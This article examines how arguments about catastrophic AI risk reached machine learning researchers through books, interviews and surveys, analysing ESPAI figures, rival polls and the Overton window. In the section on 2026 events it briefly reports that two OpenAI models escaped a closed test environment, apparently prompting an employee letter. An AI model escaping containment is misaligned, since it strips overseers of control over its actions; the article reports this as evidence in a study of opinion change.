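# How AI safety ideas spread among machine learning researchers through popular media and public discourse

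## Researchers, catastrophic risk and the range of acceptable opinion

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It underlies almost everything now called artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from such systems, including the loss of human control over them. The two fields developed largely separately. Many of the arguments that advanced AI could be disastrous came from philosophers and internet forums. They reached ML researchers through technical papers, but also through bestselling books, newspaper interviews, podcasts and social media posts. It is still unclear how far those popular channels changed researchers' minds, and how far they changed only what researchers are willing to say.

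In the 1990s, people discussed catastrophic AI risk in places such as the online group of the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of transhumanists (people who hope that technology will overcome disease, ageing and even death). The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined that group in 1996. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an attempt to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins. The book sold well, and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it, but many prominent AI researchers thought its basic claims implausible. In January 2015, a closed meeting in Puerto Rico brought researchers and safety advocates together. Its host, the Future of Life Institute (2015), credits it with helping to launch a research programme that Musk backed. General news coverage followed in 2023,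 a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, left Google that May and then headed the list of signatories to a one-sentence statement on extinction risk (Fortune, 2023). He gave so many interviews that Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* described him as a doomsaying celebrity. By September 2026, a single resignation post, by Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, could pass 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

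### Who the researchers are

ML researchers are people who build systems that learn from data or publish on them. Survey teams usually find them through the author lists of the main ML conferences, which is convenient but misses company engineers who publish little.

Academic researchers depend on one another for reviews, grants and jobs. Company researchers often have better access to the most capable models, but their remarks can hurt their employer's business. Khatchadourian reported that by 2015 companies were hiring new PhDs so fast that people in the field worried about a shortage of talent in universities. Employers can considerably influence what researchers say. In *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, Taylor (2023) quotes Hinton explaining, on leaving Google, that he wanted to discuss AI safety without worrying about the effect on the company's business, and that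 he could not do so while it paid him.

Safety specialists study how to keep AI systems under control and how to stop people misusing them. Many chose the work because they already took the danger seriously, so a high level of concern among them is weak evidence of what ML researchers in general think. Max Tegmark, the physicist who hosted the Puerto Rico meeting, told Khatchadourian that its guests did not usually share a room. Safety specialists and other AI researchers now work at the same companies. Evan Hubinger, for instance, leads a safety research team at Anthropic, and a company researcher in 2026 may work near people who spend all their time on a problem the field once laughed at.

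### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. People who worry about it may have quite different events in mind, such as a terrorist group making a pathogen with a chatbot's help, or people being unable to switch off AI systems that pursue goals nobody chose.

Legislators have used "catastrophic risk" for harms much smaller than human extinction. California's labour code (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*) applies the term to a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's foundation model (a large model that serves many purposes) will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Such incidents include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,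 and cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) has the same threshold. A researcher can accept that catastrophic risk in this sense is real and still think talk of human extinction is absurd.

Existential risk is narrower and graver than catastrophic risk. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. It classed existential risks as global and terminal, meaning they would destroy humanity or cripple it permanently, whereas the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. His *Existential Risk* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

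Under Bostrom's definition, extinction must be premature to count as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually in any case, if only because the universe will run down, so an extinction is an existential catastrophe because it comes early. The other half of Bostrom's definition matters particularly for AI, since people could survive as a species and yet have no further say over their future. Somebody who gives a single probability for existential risk from AI may be thinking mainly of death or mainly of disempowerment, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

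### The Overton window

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the mid-1990s he wanted to explain to possible donors how an organisation that takes no part in elections and casts no votes can still influence policy (Mackinac Center, 2025). He arranged all the policies on a topic along a line, from the least government interference to the most. For schooling, the line runs from no government involvement to compulsory attendance at federally controlled schools. At any given time, only one stretch of the line is politically safe. Overton's colleague Lehman (2010) writes in *‘The Overton Window’* that a policy is safe if officeholders believe they can support it and "survive the next election". After Overton died in 2003, his colleagues named this stretch the Overton window.

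According to Lehman, politicians rarely move the window themselves; social change comes first, then political change, then policy. The Mackinac Center gives the example of Prohibition, which was once federal law and which virtually no American politician would propose today. Overton's practical lesson, as summarised by the Oxford ethicist Brown, was that pressing politicians to adopt a policy the public finds unthinkable achieves little, and that a think tank does better to make the policy discussable. A book or film about AI could work in the same way, making the subject easier to raise even if most of its audience remains unconvinced. But the window is a model that a think tank devised to explain its own usefulness, and it includes no method for measuring where the edges are. Observers have to infer them from who says what and what happens to those people afterwards.

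Journalists have since applied the term "Overton window" to hardcore bands and men's shoes, and the Mackinac Center complains that people often use it incorrectly. Applying it to a scientific field stretches it too, because researchers do not face voters. They can, however, lose the respect of colleagues, a job offer, or a reviewer's good opinion of their next paper. A politician can look at a poll, but a young researcher has to guess what perhaps a few dozen senior people will tolerate, and many of those people have never stated a view. While researchers decide what to say themselves, their reactions to colleagues, even subtle ones, also help determine what others can say.

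The window also differs in what it contains. Overton's held policies, whereas a scientific community has to judge factual claims (AI could cause human extinction), research topics (how to keep a powerful system under control) and policy demands (a pause in development), which may become acceptable at different times. Khatchadourian watched Bostrom address a hall of AI researchers at the Royal Society in London in 2015, and noticed that he avoided existential risk and asked the audience to think about ethical design. The open letter that came out of Puerto Rico called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and many prominent researchers signed it, presumably more than would have signed a prediction of doom.

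Scientists also have good reasons to reject some claims. Reviewers are supposed to penalise claims with little evidence, and in 2015 a sceptic could fairly point out that AI systems could barely guide a robot to open a door. Some dismissals went much further. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", and another leading researcher compared worry about catastrophic risk to fear of overpopulation on Mars. An outsider cannot easily tell whether researchers are holding a claim to their field's ordinary standards or mocking the people who make it, and in this case they were probably doing both.

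Lichtenberg judged in September 2026 that the Overton window had never been so open to the idea of an AI apocalypse. He cited the reach of social media posts and the remarks of politicians. This evidence concerns political speech, which was Overton's own subject, and does not establish what a doctoral student can safely say in a job interview.

### Private belief, public position and action

A norm about acceptable opinion affects what researchers say but may not change what they think. It therefore helps to distinguish what researchers privately believe from what they will say publicly under their own names and from what they do, including what they work on, sign, refuse or resign from.

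Hinton continued his AI research despite his concerns about where it would lead. At the Royal Society meeting, he told Bostrom that he expected AI no sooner than 2070 and that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When asked whether humans could control such a machine, he answered that less intelligent things have no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Bostrom then asked why he did the research. "The prospect of discovery is too sweet," Hinton said, according to Khatchadourian's report of the exchange. He stayed at Google until 2023. When he left, he said that he could not talk freely while on the company's payroll, which suggests that his public position had lagged behind his beliefs for some time. The lag may have been short, though, because he also told an interviewer, in a passage that Taylor quotes, that he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether machines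 would become more intelligent than people.

Lichtenberg gives Hinton's odds of an AI-driven catastrophe as 10 to 20 per cent, but in 2024 Hinton said that he actually thought the existential risk was above 50 per cent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the advocacy book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the remark. The site's owners have good reason to prefer the higher number, but Hinton said this openly, on video. He explained that the lower figure allows for the opinions of people he knows, some of whom think the danger is smaller. Giving weight to informed colleagues is a respectable way to reach an estimate, but it means that his public number partly reflects what other people think. If those people adjust their own numbers in the same way, the stated opinion of a field can end up some distance from what its members would conclude on their own.

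### From hearing an argument to shifting a norm

For an argument about AI risk to change what a whole field treats as reasonable, researchers must first encounter it (exposure) and find it strong enough to revise a belief (persuasion). Each researcher then forms an impression of colleagues' views and likely reactions. If that impression is encouraging, or the belief is strong enough to override it, the researcher may state the belief publicly. Once enough people have done so without losing standing, the norm has shifted. Each statement also exposes other people to the argument, which can lead to more statements.

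People drop out at every stage between reading the book and publicly agreeing with it. Some reject its argument, and others accept it but keep quiet. A norm can also shift without anyone changing their mind, when people who already agreed discover that they can say so.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Yann LeCun, has described in unusual detail how he went through these steps. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, his 2023 essay, recounts his early exposure through a preprint of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of machines more capable than people. Bengio understood the argument intellectually but did not change course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, as he believed much of the AI community did, and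 he kept trying to build deliberate reasoning into neural networks.

When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two it had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on the kind of reasoning he had been working towards, and his estimate for human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He signed a letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. By his account, he read more closely about AI safety after signing, and then concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. Bengio also describes an obstacle unrelated to colleagues' opinions. To accept the argument about AI risk, he had to question the value of his own career, and he thinks people in that position tend to look for reassuring counterarguments.

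### Arguments, capable models and incidents

Bengio may have changed his mind because of the arguments, which he had known since 2019, or because he saw models do things he had thought were far off. Other researchers might also be swayed by an incident in which an AI system does visible damage or comes close to it.

These explanations imply different patterns of concern. If arguments are the main cause, concern should rise among people who encounter them, even in years when models improve slowly. If the main cause is model capability, concern should rise after new models are released, even among researchers who have read nothing about AI safety. If it is incidents, concern should jump after an accident and may then fade.

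Bengio had known the arguments for about three years when the models changed his mind within months. Both may have been necessary, and if so, the credit can't sensibly be divided between them. A researcher who had never met the argument about loss of control could take GPT-4 as simply good news for the field. Seeing the models didn't persuade everyone either. *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, another page on the advocacy book's site, acknowledges that LeCun, who saw the same releases, is still outspokenly dismissive of the danger.

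The timing makes these influences even harder to separate. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT. In the same month, according to Taylor, more than 1,100 technologists and researchers signed a letter calling for a six-month halt to developing advanced systems. Hinton's resignation became public at the start of May. Within about half a year, a typical ML researcher could have tried startling new models, read the arguments in the newspaper and learned that people they admired were alarmed. Hardly anyone in the field had one of these experiences without the others, so there is no natural comparison group.

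The causes of events in 2026 are no easier to separate. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general models) signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment, and Lichtenberg's account suggests that this incident prompted it. The escape also demonstrated the models' capability, since weaker models would not have got out. The signatories also worked at companies where arguments about AI risk had been familiar for years.

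Researchers' own explanations for changing their minds are limited evidence of what caused the change. Someone with scientific training may prefer to credit evidence rather than a podcast or a friend, and Bengio says that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking. Better evidence would come from cases where only one cause varies, such as an experiment that presents the arguments to some people and not to others. The years just after Bostrom's book come fairly close to a natural experiment, because the arguments received a great deal of publicity before any chatbot could hold a conversation. Even then, however, deep learning was advancing faster than many researchers had expected.

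## How researchers' stated views have changed since 2016

Since 2016, ML researchers have come to expect human-level machines much sooner. Their estimates of the danger have also risen, but far less, and they remain divided over whether AI should develop faster or slower. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest record of these opinions. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

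Questionnaire answers probably reflect researchers' private beliefs more than their public positions, since colleagues do not see who gave which answer. They can show that opinion in the field changed between two dates, but not why.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take its survey. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and emailed every author from the six venues whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. The team therefore does not choose whom to count as an expert. To get replies, it sends an advance notice and many reminders and pays participants around $50, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method. The 2023 invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so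 worried researchers had no special reason to open it. About 15 per cent of the people contacted took part.

For the fourth round, AI Impacts invited people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 responses, about 10 per cent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Its 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 participants, so AI Impacts must be mistaken in calling this the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time.

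AI Impacts gives each participant a random selection of its survey questions, so most questions reach between 5 and 50 per cent of participants. In 2023, an average of 96 per cent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Some critics saw the small numbers beside particular questions and wrongly concluded that many participants had skipped them. Random assignment makes each smaller group a fair sample of everyone who took part, and it lets AI Impacts test whether wording matters by phrasing the same question differently for different groups.

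The survey has three versions of its question about human extinction. In the general version, participants give the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version concerns only cases where this happens because people can't control advanced AI systems, and the third is limited to the next 100 years. About half of the participants get the general version, and about a quarter get each of the others. In a separate question, all participants estimate how likely it is that the effect of very advanced AI will be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example.

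Each round of ESPAI takes a fresh sample of authors. Someone who published in 2015 and then left research would not be invited in 2024, while a student with a first conference paper would. If newcomers take AI risk more seriously than the people they replace, average concern will rise even if nobody changes their mind. ESPAI therefore measures opinion among publishing researchers, and nobody can tell from it how much of a change comes from persuasion and how much from new people entering the field.

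### Earlier dates for human-level machines

AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. It combines the individual forecasts and reports the year when the combined probability reaches 50 per cent. The table uses the dates Portfolio.hu gives from the latest report.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
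|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Response rate | above 15% | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines outperform humans at every task | 2061 | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, general wording | not asked | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Publications differ slightly on the 2022 date, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives as 2060. Either way, the forecast hardly changed in the six years after 2016. It then moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, held before and after ChatGPT's release, and another five years earlier in the 14 months to December 2024. Participants' estimate of the time left until such machines exist fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years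 in 2024.

These dates depend heavily on which question researchers are asked. In the same survey, AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to take over every human occupation, which should happen fairly soon after they can do every task better and more cheaply than people. But in 2024, the 50 per cent date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording probably explain some of it.

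The direction of change is more trustworthy than either date, because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from round to round, so any bias from their wording should be about the same each time. The forecast for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey and then to 2098.

Researchers in general did not become more afraid of powerful AI as they came to expect it sooner, although Bengio did in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the third round to October 2023, seven months after GPT-4 came out. By then the forecast date for human-level machines had moved more than a decade earlier, yet the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5 per cent on the general wording, as in 2022. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5 per cent, as in 2016. The shorter timelines are therefore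 weak evidence that the field had grown more frightened by 2023, since a researcher can expect a technology soon and still believe it will be safe.

### The median that doubled

The medians moved in the next round. On the general wording, the median rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in December 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, so the doubled median alone does not show that researchers' fear of extinction doubled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 2023 mean and median come from 1,321 answers.

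The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. People prefer round figures when they estimate something so uncertain, so many answer 5 or 10 per cent but hardly anyone answers 7. The median therefore tends to stay on one popular number until enough people have moved past it, and then it jumps to the next.

Suppose 52 of 100 researchers answer 5 per cent or less, the other 48 answer 10 per cent or more, and the median is 5 per cent. If three people change their answer from 5 to 10 per cent, the median doubles to 10 per cent, although the other 97 answers stay the same and the mean rises by only 0.15 of a percentage point.

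A similar difference appeared within the 2023 round between groups randomly assigned different wordings of the question. The group that got the general wording gave a median of 5 per cent, and the group asked only about loss of control gave 10 per cent. The narrower question should have the lower answer, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction. If a few extra words can double the median, a doubling from one year to the next needs some corroboration.

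A better measure is the share of researchers who put the danger at 10 per cent or more. For 2023, IFLScience quotes a range from the survey paper of 41.2 to 51.4 per cent, depending on the wording. The top figure must belong to the loss-of-control question, the only one with a median as high as 10 per cent. On the general wording, the share was therefore between 41.2 per cent and about half. In 2024, the median was 10 per cent, so the share was at least half. The share could therefore have risen considerably or hardly at all.

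Across all three wordings in 2024, 51 per cent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent, according to Portfolio.hu. In 2023, the combined share giving at least 10 per cent was between 44 and 48 per cent, weighted by the number of people who got each wording. The increase was therefore about 3 to 7 percentage points. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of slightly more than 3 points about one time in twenty. Concern probably did rise among the people who answered, but only a few more in every hundred gave at least 10 per cent.

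The mean has a different weakness, because a few extreme answers can change it a lot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. If three researchers in a hundred went from 20 to 90 per cent, they would account for the whole 2.1-point rise. In both years, the mean was well above the median because a minority thought the danger was very high, so neither figure alone describes the field's views.

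People who cite these figures outside the survey tend to drop the qualifications. IFLScience called the 2023 median of 5 per cent the mean, when the mean was more than three times as high. On a programme described in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI, cited the AI Impacts survey for a median view of "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The number was right, but the question also covers disempowerment, and Grace suspects that many participants have something other than literal extinction in mind. Some said so in their written comments. AI Impacts counts this among the survey's real weaknesses and accepts that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead.

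### Faster, slower or the same

Researchers who see a greater danger do not necessarily want to slow down. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts asked what global rate of AI progress over the next five years would make participants most optimistic. Portfolio.hu reports that 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent chose the current speed and 34 per cent chose slower. Support for "much slower" grew from 5 per cent in 2023 to 9 per cent, but the field remained roughly evenly split. Participants agreed far more about research, with 72 per cent wanting more or much more work on AI safety.

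Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. He was almost certainly describing a poll by the news site Cybernews, since the figures match. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on that poll, Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI or ML, including preprints not yet peer reviewed. On frontier development, 39.2 per cent wanted it to slow down and 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause, a milder position than Sandle's "stopping" suggests. Together these groups made up 54.9 per cent of respondents, while another 25.5 per cent would keep the current pace.

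Comparing this result with the 34 per cent who chose "slower" in 2024 does not show that researchers have shifted towards slowing AI down, because the two surveys asked very different questions. AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole and what would make people optimistic, while Cybernews asked what should happen to the most advanced systems and offered a pause as an option. A researcher who wants AI to spread faster through medicine and science could consistently want a few companies to slow down. The Cybernews sample is also very small. Even if it were random, the true figure for slowing or pausing could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 65 per cent, and people who answer an online poll about AI are not a random sample.

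The Cybernews poll is still useful because it was taken after a summer of AI security incidents that came too late for the 2024 round of ESPAI. Of its respondents, 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8 per cent ruled it out. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while 29.1 per cent expected a bad one.

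The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts a question closer to the ESPAI wording. It asked how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the replies. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers gave 60 to 80 per cent. Other participants thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number. A hand-picked group of 50 is not enough to measure the balance of opinion, but the replies showed the same wide spread that AI Impacts finds among thousands of researchers.

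### Why only 3 per cent name existential risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, whose results seem to contradict ESPAI. The team wanted to find out whether the public debate, which they describe as dominated by a few powerful voices, represents the field. Tech Brew (2025) puts the number of respondents at 4,260 and dates the survey to summer 2024, only months before the latest ESPAI round. The team asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the replies by hand. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio.hu reports. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team answered, "Our survey suggests not".

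That answer goes further than the question allows. A person can have only one greatest worry, and it needn't be the worst thing that could happen. A researcher might think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually disempower humanity, and be nearly certain that it is already flooding the internet with fakes. Asked what worries her most, she may well write "misinformation". She would then be among both the 97 per cent in the London survey and the 51 per cent in ESPAI, without contradicting herself.

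ESPAI contains evidence that many researchers think this way. AI Impacts also asks them how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83 per cent said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77 per cent said the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent said so about powerful AI with badly set goals. The respondents, whose median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 10 per cent, therefore ranked that risk below misinformation. The London team's participants would presumably have done much the same if pressed.

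The format of a survey question strongly affects how common a concern appears. In the Cybernews poll, participants picked the greatest danger of the next ten years from a short list. Of these, 20.4 per cent chose AI systems pursuing goals that their designers did not intend, 37.9 per cent chose human misuse, and 28.2 per cent chose structural effects such as concentrated power. The share for misaligned AI was nearly seven times the London team's 3 per cent. The two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but listing misaligned AI as an option must explain much of it.

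*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. It reports on 272 international experts, who each chose three top concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 kinds of risk. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often, by 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5 per cent. Small shares are normal with so many risks to choose from. The experts had also rated the severity of risks in their own specialities, and the two rankings sometimes differed. For example, over-reliance on AI came eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth for severity.

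In the two big surveys, most researchers expected AI to do more good than harm. In the London survey, 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought them about equal and only 9 per cent saw more risks. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts reported that nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, so researchers' optimism does not show that they think the technology is safe.

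Still, the 3 per cent figure shows that very few researchers in 2024 thought first of existential risk when asked about AI, which probability estimates do not measure. This matters as much as the estimates for a study of how such ideas spread, because a researcher who would write "10 per cent" when prompted, but otherwise never thinks about the risk, is unlikely to bring it up in conversation.

### Who answers, and who is missing

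The most common objection to ESPAI is that people worried about AI may be more likely to respond. This kind of selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the extinction question beforehand, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' 16.2 per cent. In their write-up, the organisers attribute the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend.

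AI Impacts has several replies, mostly based on the 2023 round. The invitation did not mention risk, so few people can have known that the survey would ask about it. Few left when they found out, since 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the final page. In 2022, Grace tried different combinations of logos and affiliations on the invitations, some naming organisations known for their work on AI risk, and found no systematic effect on the response rate. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

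Her best evidence comes from participants who had hardly thought about the subject. AI Impacts asked people how much they had previously thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 per cent chose the highest option, "a great deal", which roughly caps the share of committed safety researchers in the sample. Among people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5 per cent, the same as for all respondents. People with so little interest in AI risk would not have spent a quarter of an hour on a questionnaire to promote it, so this is convincing evidence that activists did not create the 2023 median.

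The change from 2023 to 2024 is harder to judge because the response rate fell from 15 per cent to 10 per cent. A bias cancels out of a comparison only if it stays the same from round to round. Suppose that 46 per cent of researchers put the danger at 10 per cent or more in both years, and that the 2023 sample reflected this accurately. If 11 per cent of those researchers replied in 2024, against 9 per cent of the others, the survey would show a rise to 51 per cent even though nobody had changed their mind. Such a small difference in response rates would be very hard to detect. Grace gave people who declined the 2024 survey a link to explain why, but only 12 used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down.

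Other differences in response rates could bias the results in different directions. In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84 per cent of the usual rate, and those who did reply gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate would make the field look less worried than it is.

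AI Impacts also points out that the alternatives are no better protected against this kind of bias. The London team got replies from 4 per cent of the people it contacted and, according to Grace, does not appear to have reported any attempt to reduce or measure the bias. She also notes that the team excluded a fifth of its completed surveys. AI Impacts later dropped a larger share of its own 2024 responses, 23 per cent, though it did so because those people should not have been invited.

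A deeper criticism is that the way the question is asked produces the answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argues that framing questions in terms of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts replies that half of the participants were asked about everyday problems such as misinformation and inequality before they were asked about extinction. That addresses the order of the questions but not Dietterich's main point that people asked for the probability of a catastrophe may feel obliged to give a number. A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues lends this concern some support. They first showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". People gave extinction probabilities almost a million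 times lower than with the ordinary question.

Grace answers that nobody has repeated this result, as far as she knows, and that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million chance would round it to 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. She adds that participants who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or slightly higher estimates than those who haven't, though one would expect reflection to lower inflated guesses. These are fair points, but people who think the danger is negligible may also be the least likely to spend time on it. The safest reading of ESPAI is that a large share of researchers are unwilling to dismiss the danger, but there is probably no definite answer to whether a given researcher "really" believes 5 per cent or 1 per cent.

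The people building the most capable systems are also under-represented. AI Impacts acknowledges that frontier companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. This probably makes the forecasts for human-level machines later than they would be in a full sample. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on 25 interviews from August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the researchers at frontier companies. Even so, 20 of the 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

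The effect of the missing company researchers on the extinction figures is harder to judge. Those who speak publicly are often very worried, but they are a self-selected group. After Coxon's resignation, the non-profit Palisade Research released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented. Colleagues who consider the subject overblown have little reason to give such an interview and may not want to annoy their employer.

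Surveys that go back to the same people avoid some of these problems, because a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change of mind. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and people with a strong forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers its eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Its questions are mainly about the speed and effects of AI progress, and its members disagree widely. In 2025, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famously hard questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent or less. According to Portfolio.hu, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading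 AI companies.

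## Podcasts, interviews, books and films that carry the arguments to researchers

An ML researcher can pick up an argument about AI risk from a podcast or a newspaper, or from a colleague who heard the podcast. Sociologists described the indirect route in the 1940s. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues followed voters in an Ohio county through the 1940 presidential election. They expected to find that radio and newspapers had swayed the voters, but voters mentioned conversations more often. They proposed that ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject closely, and from them to everyone else. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld examined this "two-step flow" among about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, and published the results as *Personal Influence* in 1955. The opinion leaders in Decatur were mostly ordinary people of the same social standing as those they influenced. Women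 usually went to different people for advice on fashion and on politics.

On this model, a doctoral student who listens to three-hour interviews may well be the person who spreads ideas about AI risk in a laboratory. Audience figures don't count the people that student talks to. Later research qualified the model by showing that most people hear big news directly from the media, while conversation does more to shape how they interpret it. On social media, a researcher may see a post and several colleagues' opinions of it within a minute.

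Opinion leaders can spread rebuttals as well as warnings. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who has taught ML to a huge online audience, writes a newsletter that is widely read in the field. In June 2023, a week after Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, he sent his readers a letter titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, in which he relayed objections from the Stanford researcher Chris Manning, the linguist Emily Bender, an article in The Atlantic and an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen. The letter brought The Atlantic's argument to people who trusted Ng's technical judgement but did not read the magazine.

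### Length, depth and who turns up

The popular formats differ in how much argument they can hold and in who is there to receive it. The figures below are rough.

| | Length | Audience | Technical depth | Who attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long interview | One to three hours | Thousands to millions | High if the host knows the field | Followers of the host or guest |
| News report | A few minutes | Often millions | Low | Almost anyone, including people not looking for it |
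| Book | Ten hours or more | Usually thousands; far more for a bestseller | Can be high | People curious enough to buy it |
| Film | About two hours | Up to millions | Usually low | People who choose to watch a film about AI |

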